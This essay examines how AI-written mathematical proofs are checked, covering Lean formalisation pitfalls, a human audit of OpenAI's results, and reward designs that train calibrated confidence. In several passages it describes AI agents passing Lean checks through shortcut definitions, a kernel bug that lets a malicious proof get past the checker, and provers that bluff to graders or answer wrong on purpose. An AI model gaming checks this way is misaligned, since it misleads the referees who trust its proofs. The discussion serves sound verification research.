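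A small example shows why the formal statement has to include the ICC condition. The numbers 0 to 3, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, can be added in two ways. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10 (any carry beyond the left-hand digit is dropped). Without carrying, 01 + 01 = 00. These are different groups, because only in the second does every element added to itself give 00. Yet they have the same algebra, and both have property (T), as every finite group does. If a formal statement left out ICC, this pair would disprove it, and Lean would accept the proof. A finite group cannot be ICC, so the pair has no bearing on Connes's actual conjecture.

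OpenAI's counterexample uses a similar difference between carrying and not carrying, inside infinite groups. Within a day, a critique appeared that claimed the groups were not ICC. Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. They add that the critique's text looked machine-generated, that the institution behind it seemed to exist only as a website, and that some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, they could find no public sign that a specialist had read the 223-line formal statement and explained what it meant.

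The formal statement should have settled this objection. According to Kallel and El Louadi, it includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean could not have accepted the theorem without a proof that the groups satisfy that condition. Lean's kernel also checks the lemmas used to establish the condition, though Kallel and El Louadi argue that reading the statement isn't enough because the critics questioned those lemmas. A mistake in the manuscript's version of the lemmas would make its explanation wrong but would not affect the formal theorem. A specialist still had to judge the other definitions, including those of property (T) and the algebra.

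An independent result has since confirmed that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructs a different pair of groups that share an algebra. Zhou had assembled a preliminary manuscript with help from GPT-5.6 Sol by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's pair confirms only part of what OpenAI proved, because OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. According to MathWorld, OpenAI's construction also answers Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a conditional Lean version of Zhou's counterexample, which assumes some of what the argument needs.

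### What the human audit found

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any of the main results, but the reviewers had not checked everything.

| Result | Assessments | Reservations and later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive all the estimates |
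| Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some parts need further specialist checking |
| Non-sofic groups | 2 | Two later papers build on the method |
| Connes's conjecture | 1 | Zhou independently found it false |
| Arithmetic circuits | 3 | Reviewers wanted clearer credit for older methods |
| Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | The reviewers withdrew a claimed error |
| Closest vector problem | 2 | A later paper gives a stronger theorem |
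| Ehrhart's conjecture | 2 | One reviewer asked for major revision |
| Ramsey numbers | 1 | No error found |
| Extremal graph theory | 2 | One calculation needs its steps shown |

The claimed error in the quantum result came from a faulty copy of the paper's text. In the original, a line over a symbol showed that a probability referred to failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the line, so the formula appeared to refer to success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula.

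The reviewer who wanted major revision of the paper on Ehrhart's conjecture found no counterexample but complained that several analytic passages were too compressed to check. OpenAI had also proved the result in Lean with no placeholders, so the weakness is in the readable argument, not necessarily in the theorem. The paper on extremal graph theory used the booster "direct" for the calculation whose steps it left out. The auditors treated this as an omission and asked for the derivation.

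A Lean proof thus gives only limited support to the manuscript it accompanies. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) make this point about their own system in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*. Once a person has confirmed that the formal and informal statements match, a successful check establishes that the formal proof is valid. The informal proof could still contain a mistake, because the formal one may reach the same theorem by another route, and someone who learns the method from the informal proof could learn a false step.

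The audit is useful but not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project, wrote some of the reviews, and wrote the article with help from AI. The 18 assessments didn't come from 18 separate reviewers, and three of the results had only one assessment each. The later papers are a different kind of evidence, because mathematicians outside the project had their own reasons to understand the results.

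### A theorem that says nothing

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its hypotheses, not whether the hypotheses can ever be true. It therefore accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem one_eq_two (n : Nat)
    (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 1 = 2 := by
  omega
```

The theorem is that if some number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, then 1 = 2. No such number exists, so nobody can ever use the theorem to conclude that 1 = 2. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so `omega` only had to find the contradiction between `h₁` and `h₂`. The proof is valid and has no placeholders or unusual axioms, but the theorem gives no information about 1 or 2.

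The contradiction is easy to see here because the hypotheses are next to each other, but in research mathematics it can be hidden several definitions deep. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of how large numbers of particles move, in which a statement referred to a class of "test" functions. Human reviewers noticed that the class contained only the zero function, so the statement was trivially true. A simple safeguard is to ask for a nontrivial example that satisfies all the hypotheses. The theorem above would fail this check because no value of n satisfies its hypotheses.

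### How often formal statements are wrong

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal theorem it is meant to express. Misformalisations are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. The team, which included Buzzard, wrote the statements by hand, used Mathlib's definitions wherever possible, and reviewed each statement in depth. Then they had AI models audit every file three times.

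The AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In another seven cases, the published theorem was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that involves the logarithm of a number ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. The team fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another misformalisation since.

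These were mostly the easier statements to formalise. The team rated the main results of 207 papers for difficulty, and 36 of the 50 it chose came from the easiest of five levels. Harder statements need more new definitions, which leave more room for mistakes. If each of the 12 statement files in OpenAI's release had an independent 22% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all 12 were right would be about 5%. That is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's files had been through AI review, the method Browning and colleagues used to find their mistakes.

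Browning and colleagues also report that FormalConjectures, a repository of formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations by October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements. Fixing such errors is thus a routine part of maintaining a large collection. These figures don't give an error rate, because one statement may have needed several fixes and others may still be wrong.

Some are subtle enough that experts miss them for years. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The statement allowed for an error term c/r when measuring density inside a ball of radius r. The intended theorem needs one value of c that works for every arrangement, but the version Thomas Hales proved let c depend on the arrangement. This version is weaker, and it differs from the intended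 theorem only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a c".

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can fully take over the comparison between a formal statement and its informal meaning. To check the match mechanically, a computer would need a formal version of the informal question, and someone would then have to check that version. This argument is sound for formal checking, but a language model can still help by comparing a paper with a Lean file much as a person does. In the Annals project, AI found mistakes that specialists had missed, and people then judged whether the findings were right.

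### Placeholders, axioms and shortcuts

Authors who want to postpone part of a Lean proof can write `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := by sorry
```

Lean compiles this file with only a warning, so a file that compiles may not contain a complete proof. `sorry` adds an axiom that assumes whatever is missing. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and auditors use the list to find placeholders. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of one model's results on one benchmark, which rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on placeholders.

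Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. An author can add an axiom that declares some "standard result" true without proving it. This is the closest thing in Lean to writing "by a standard argument", but the added axiom appears by name in the list. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended that independent checkers compute the list themselves, because Lean's command for displaying it is interface code that may have bugs.

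An axiom list does not show whether a definition contains a shortcut. If a model defined "prime" so that every number counted as prime, it could give a complete and valid proof that 9 is prime. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in one group of AI research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by means of a shortcut in a definition.

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that guards against some of these tricks. It takes one file with the trusted statement and another with the proposed proof. If the check passes, the second file proves the same statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. A model therefore can't pass the check by redefining "prime" in its proof. Comparator relies on the first file being trustworthy, and in the August release OpenAI supplied both files. The tool can confirm that OpenAI proved the statements it wrote down, but not that those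 statements correctly express the famous problems.

The kernel can also have bugs, though they are rare. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one that Lean's developers fixed on 28 July, four days before the release. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one, and to get past Comparator. OpenAI's proofs specify version 4.32.0, which predates the fix. A proof would be very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, and anyone can rule this out by rechecking the proofs in a patched version.

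A second checker adds protection because a false proof would have to get past both. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check all of Mathlib and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original. The protection isn't absolute, since the researcher who found the July bug showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in another checker.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different precautions for honest authors, who may make mistakes, and for malicious ones, who may try to mislead. AI models don't fit neatly into either group. A model whose training rewards it for passing the check could learn to exploit a weak definition without anyone intending to deceive. The stricter precautions seem sensible for AI-written Lean proofs, particularly since they take little extra human time.

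### Is formal proof the answer?

Tao and Buzzard are among the mathematicians who think formal proof solves most of the problem in principle. It appeals to Tao partly because it helps people collaborate. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and recombine them, confident that each piece is correct. They don't need to trust whoever or whatever solved it. Buzzard has said of computer errors that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the check on another machine or with another program.

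Asking for a formal proof has also become more reasonable, because AI can now write one quickly. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, which quotes a July 2026 post by Buzzard, recounts how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of the Erdős counterexample. OpenAI had announced the counterexample only the month before. Riehl told Science Friday that there is an argument for throwing away any AI proof that humans can't understand and that is written only in ordinary language, and asking for a formal one instead.

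Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He was writing about the October manuscripts, but his point applies equally to the August results.

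Friedman is right that most people who cite a Lean proof have neither read it nor run the check. Mathematicians also rely on authority when they use a published theorem without checking its proof, as many told Weber and Mejia-Ramos. Lean's kernel has two advantages over a human checker. It checks the whole proof, while a referee may skip pages, and anyone with a computer can repeat its check, while few people can repeat a specialist's. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so readers still depend on whoever compared the two.

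Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should give insight into why the theorem is true. A computer can check a formal proof that no one understands. This is no reason to doubt the theorem, and someone who only needs to rely on it may not mind. But megabytes of code give little help to a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem. The audit suggests that a proof can be both checked by computer and understood by people, since mathematicians have already built on the ideas behind the result on non-sofic groups.

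Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, go further and argue that language models can't be relied on to use the same concepts as human mathematicians, and that neither computer verification nor human checking can give a model's proof proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. Their worry about concepts fits the evidence on misformalisation, where the steps are valid but a definition is wrong. Their conclusion about justification is harder to accept for a theorem whose statement uses only familiar definitions. Once people agree on what such a statement means, a valid derivation supports it equally well whether a person or a model wrote it.

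### "Verified in Lean" as a new confident signal

The label could come to affect readers the way boosters do. Le Duc and Liberti think people who know about formal systems tend to trust a "formally certified" proof beyond all doubt. An error in such a proof would then be especially hard to catch, because readers would believe a computer had already ruled it out. Pilots and doctors have made a similar mistake by relying too much on machines. No experiment has tested whether the label makes mathematicians read formal statements less carefully.

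News reports can make certification in Lean seem to cover more than it does. When OpenAI announced in September that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, Scientific American reported that certifying the result in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that the theorem concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. Mathematicians were also still comparing the Lean statement with the published claim. A reader who saw only the headline and the word "certified" could be certain that OpenAI had proved the version without an outside force, which nobody had claimed.

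Unlike "clearly", though, "verified in Lean" makes a definite claim that a reader can test:

1. Find the formal statement and compare it with the headline, including every definition that doesn't come from Mathlib.
2. Try the definitions on easy cases. A definition of "prime" should include 7 and exclude 9.
3. Look for a nontrivial example that satisfies all the hypotheses.
4. List the axioms and look for placeholders or anything beyond the standard three.
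5. Run the check again with an up-to-date version of Lean and a second kernel.
6. Find out who compared the formal statement with the original problem, and whether they know the subject.

Steps 4 and 5 are mechanical, and a journal could require them of every author. Steps 1 to 3 take expertise. For the Connes statement, Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a qualified reader could read the 223 lines in an afternoon but might need days to be sure that the definitions mean what they should. Few people know both Lean and von Neumann algebras well enough to do this, and they are busy with their own research.

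Kallel and El Louadi therefore propose that journals name and credit the person who does this job. They would also replace the single label with four levels. At the lowest level, only the kernel has checked the proof. They place the August release at the second level, where the author has also separated the statements so that others can review them. The third level requires a named expert to review the statement, and the fourth requires a published argument that the statement matches the original problem.

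## Training a model to say when its proof may be wrong

When nobody has checked a proof in Lean, readers depend on its author to tell them which steps are doubtful. Developers have begun to train AI models to do this. One model learned to find faults in its own competition proofs, and another learned to state confidence levels close to how often it was right. The second model was much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects, and neither project tested its model's warnings on referees.

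### Four policies for wording

"Decoupling tone from correctness" could describe either a problem or a remedy. The problem is that when a model sounds equally sure of everything, its tone is unconnected with its correctness. The remedy is for developers to remove confident wording so that it can't sway anyone. Training a model to hedge its doubtful steps instead ties tone more closely to correctness.

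The table compares four policies, using the first section's claim that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. The model has not checked that the convergence is uniform.

| Policy | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Matched wording: the tone follows the chance of being right | "The limit is continuous if the convergence is uniform, which I have not checked." |
| Neutral wording: no boosters or hedges anywhere | "The limit is continuous." |
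| Separate report: an assertive proof, then a confidence figure and a list of unchecked steps | "Clearly, the limit is continuous." After the proof: "70% likely to be correct. Not checked: uniform convergence in step 12." |
| No change | "Clearly, the limit is continuous." |

Neutral wording is the easiest to achieve, because the model doesn't need to know which steps are weak. But it doesn't help a referee find them. It might not lower trust much either, since readers in Zhou and colleagues' study relied on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones.

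Matched wording and a separate report both require the model to estimate where it may be wrong. Matched wording keeps the hedge with the step when someone copies the step into another paper. A separate report is easier to test, because a developer can compare "70%" with the share of proofs given that rating that turn out to be right, while "I believe" has no agreed percentage. Both training methods described below produce something close to a separate report.

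Leaving the wording alone would be reasonable if every proof went through a formal check, or if experiments showed that tone doesn't affect referees.

### A prover that grades itself

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate checker could easily find flaws. Their method uses three roles:

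1. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors or serious gaps. It learned from proofs that mathematical experts had scored.
2. The meta-verifier checks the verifier's work. Without it, a verifier could invent faults in a flawed proof and still earn full reward for the right score. The meta-verifier judges whether the faults exist and justify the score.
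3. The prover writes a proof and then assesses it on the same scale.

Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself. The verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before.

If the prover's response has the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

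where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. The table gives the reward when m has its highest value, 1.

| Verifier's score | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

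The prover earns the most in every row by scoring its own proof accurately. A prover with a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. Training on approval alone can instead reward bluffing whenever the grader misses the error.

However, this reward doesn't train the prover to state a probability. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. If m is 1, claiming a score of 1 earns on average 60% of the reward for self-assessment, claiming 0.5 earns 50%, and claiming 0 earns 40%. The prover should therefore claim a perfect score whether the proof's chance of being perfect is 60% or 99%, and a reader can't tell from the score which it is.

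The prover's instructions also forbid it to cite a result without proving it, which would rule out many of the false citations that First Proof's referees found. They include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" According to the instructions, the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

With a lot of computing time per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work.

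Shao and colleagues also generated 32 proofs for each of 31 olympiad-level problems and selected the one the model had scored highest. The selected proofs were significantly better than the average proof, so the model's scores did carry some information about quality. But the researchers judged the proofs with their own verifier, which they had also used to train the prover. If both missed the same kind of error, the prover's scores would look more accurate than they were. The results also do not include how often a proof that the model scored 1 was wrong, which is the figure a referee would most want.

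Later projects have reused or modified this approach. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on the Nemotron models, with a prompt that repeats DeepSeek's instructions for self-rating. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels that come partly from Lean. In its benchmark, a proof counts as correct if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the formal and informal steps match. Lean won't make the same mistakes as a language model, but the reviewing model might, and it could overlook a mismatch between the two versions.

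### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state the probability that its answer was right. The usual training on problems with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

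reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and positive otherwise, so the model earns most by reporting p. It then earns p² on average. This grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

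| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward needs both parts. With only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them, a risk that Damani and colleagues see in earlier methods. The logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, also makes the true probability the best report, but it can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right would earn about −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. With the squared penalty, the honest attempt would earn 0.01 on average, so trying is still slightly better.

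Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and another on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on the trained subject | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error |
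|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
| Mathematics: reward for right answers only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Mathematics: with confidence penalty | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| HotpotQA: reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
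| HotpotQA: with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On the trained subjects, the penalty made stated confidence much more accurate and lowered answer accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other subjects, stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points. This is a serious limitation for research mathematics, because a new proof will often be unlike anything in the training problems.

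Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A model that is right 73% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 73% confidence, but that would not help anyone find the errors. In mathematics, the model trained with the penalty ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained only on right answers did so 47% of the time.

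Training with the penalty reduced calibration error much more than instructing a model to consider its uncertainty. When the researchers gave these instructions to the HotpotQA model trained only to give right answers, its error fell from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 9 points without writing an analysis of its uncertainty and 3 points with one.

In mathematics, the written analyses were often generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. A model's confidence figures can therefore improve without the model giving a useful list of unchecked steps. Damani and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger one. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%.

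Research in 2026 has found further problems with training a model to write its confidence as a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the model learns only from the figures it states during training. If it nearly always states 95%, it gets little chance to learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, the model tends to state the same few figures for both right and wrong answers. Its method adjusts the confidence estimate directly, without having the model write a number, and the paper reports that this gave the best accuracy and calibration in its comparison. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared penalty but also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

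*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the model's confidence with its success rate over several attempts at the same question, so every attempt has the same target, whether or not it succeeded. A referee could learn from the resulting figure how often the model solves such a problem, but not whether this particular proof is one of the successes.

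### Forty steps at 99%

Small doubts about single steps add up, so a proof needs a confidence figure for the whole argument as well as one for each step. If a proof has forty steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that they are all sound is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

Now suppose that 39 steps each have a 99.9% chance of being sound and the last has only a 70% chance. The whole proof again has a 67% chance, but a hedge on the weak step would be very useful, because the chance would rise to 96% if a referee confirmed that step. In the first proof, confirming any one step would raise the chance by less than one percentage point. A referee can use the figure for the whole proof to see how much doubt there is, and the hedges to see whether checking a few steps could remove it.

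In a real proof, errors in different steps are rarely independent. If each of forty steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole proof is sound can be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 99%, if they always do, for example because they all come from one misread definition. The model therefore has to estimate this chance separately instead of calculating it from the chances for each step. The squared penalty could train it to do so if developers had a reliable verdict on each proof.

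*SCOPE* (2026) shows how small errors can add up in a proof. On 20 control problems, a model that wrote out complete proofs reproduced each number correctly about 79% of the time. An average proof contained about 15 numbers, so if the errors were independent, only about 3% of such proofs would have every number right. On the main test of 218 problems, none of the model's proofs passed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

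Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic also discourages unnecessary caveats and considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate people. A model that hedged every lemma, including those it had good reason to be sure of, would break these rules.

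The constitution makes an exception for "performative" assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. For example, Claude can write a persuasive essay on request without agreeing with it. The word "clearly" in a journal-style proof does not seem to qualify, even if the user asked for that style, because a mathematician who asks for a proof normally expects the model to mean what it writes.

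OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The company announced a new version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage critical of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", a habit that training on graders' approval could encourage.

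Matched wording or a separate report would fit both companies' rules, but an assertive proof that hid the model's doubts would not. The rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, which training may not achieve. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules.

### Convention, lost trust and hidden errors

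A proof is unfinished if its author has not checked a step, and hedging that step makes this clear. Some mathematicians may still object that proofs are assertive by convention and that a hedged proof looks unfinished. But mathematicians already have accepted ways to state what they have not proved. For decades they published theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and said so openly. Reporting the model's doubts separately would also let the proof keep its usual style.

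Another objection is that hedges can make readers distrust sound work. Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges did this, and even well-calibrated warnings can lead readers to reject sound proofs. If proofs are accurately labeled as 67% likely to be correct, about 67 of every 100 are sound, and a journal that rejected everything labeled below 90% would reject all of them. The journal would do better to use the label to decide how much checking a proof needs.

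A company whose model admits doubts could also be at a disadvantage against a competitor whose model doesn't. Journals could reduce this problem by requiring the same report of doubts with every AI-written proof.

A model can also be confident and wrong, which is a harder problem. If a 99% confidence label is accurate, one in every hundred proofs with that label is still flawed, and nothing in its wording sets it apart. Training can make this worse, because when the verifier misses an error, the prover earns a reward for its confidence in the flawed proof.

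It is unclear whether models are generally worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in other models' proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o3 graded its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no compelling evidence that models are generally biased when grading their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own proofs correctly and 89% of o3's. But o3 again did worse on its own proofs (81%) than on Gemini's (92%). For some models at least, a different checker is likely to find errors the model would miss, however well its developers train it to express doubt.

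### Would reliable warnings make readers careless?

If a model's warnings are usually right, readers have good reason to spend less time on the proofs it does not flag, and they may miss the errors in them. This has apparently not been tested with mathematicians, but the evidence from other readers is worrying. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants were less likely to check facts elsewhere when each step came with an uncertainty score. Radiologists in Taib's study looked less closely at mammograms in which the AI had missed a cancer.

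Whether warnings would do more harm than good depends on how many flawed proofs the model flags. Suppose a model writes 100 flawed proofs among many sound ones. Without warnings, referees catch 60 of the flawed proofs and miss 40. With warnings, referees catch 90% of the flawed proofs that the model flags, but may become less careful with the proofs it doesn't flag. The table gives the number of flawed proofs that referees miss.

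| Flawed proofs the model flags | Referees catch 60% of the others | Referees catch 30% of the others | Referees catch none of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| 20 | 34 | 58 | 82 |

If the model flags 80 of the 100, fewer errors survive than before, even if nobody checks the other proofs. If it flags only 20, the warnings help only if referees still catch more than about half of the rest. The objection is therefore strongest against mediocre warnings that readers trust too much. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar subjects suggest that warnings on research proofs could be of this kind.

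The harm from surviving errors depends on where they are as well as how many there are. If the model's warnings were good, most of these errors would be in the proofs that readers trust most, so other mathematicians would be more likely to build on them.

Journals could limit this danger with random checks. An editor might send one in twenty of the most confident proofs for a full review, without telling the referee how confident the model was. This would catch some errors and test the confidence labels. If five out of fifty proofs labelled 99% were wrong, the editor would know not to trust that label. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people stopped trusting confident but wrong advisers when they received free feedback, but rarely bought feedback when it had a price. Random checks would give every reader that feedback without each having to check the proofs.
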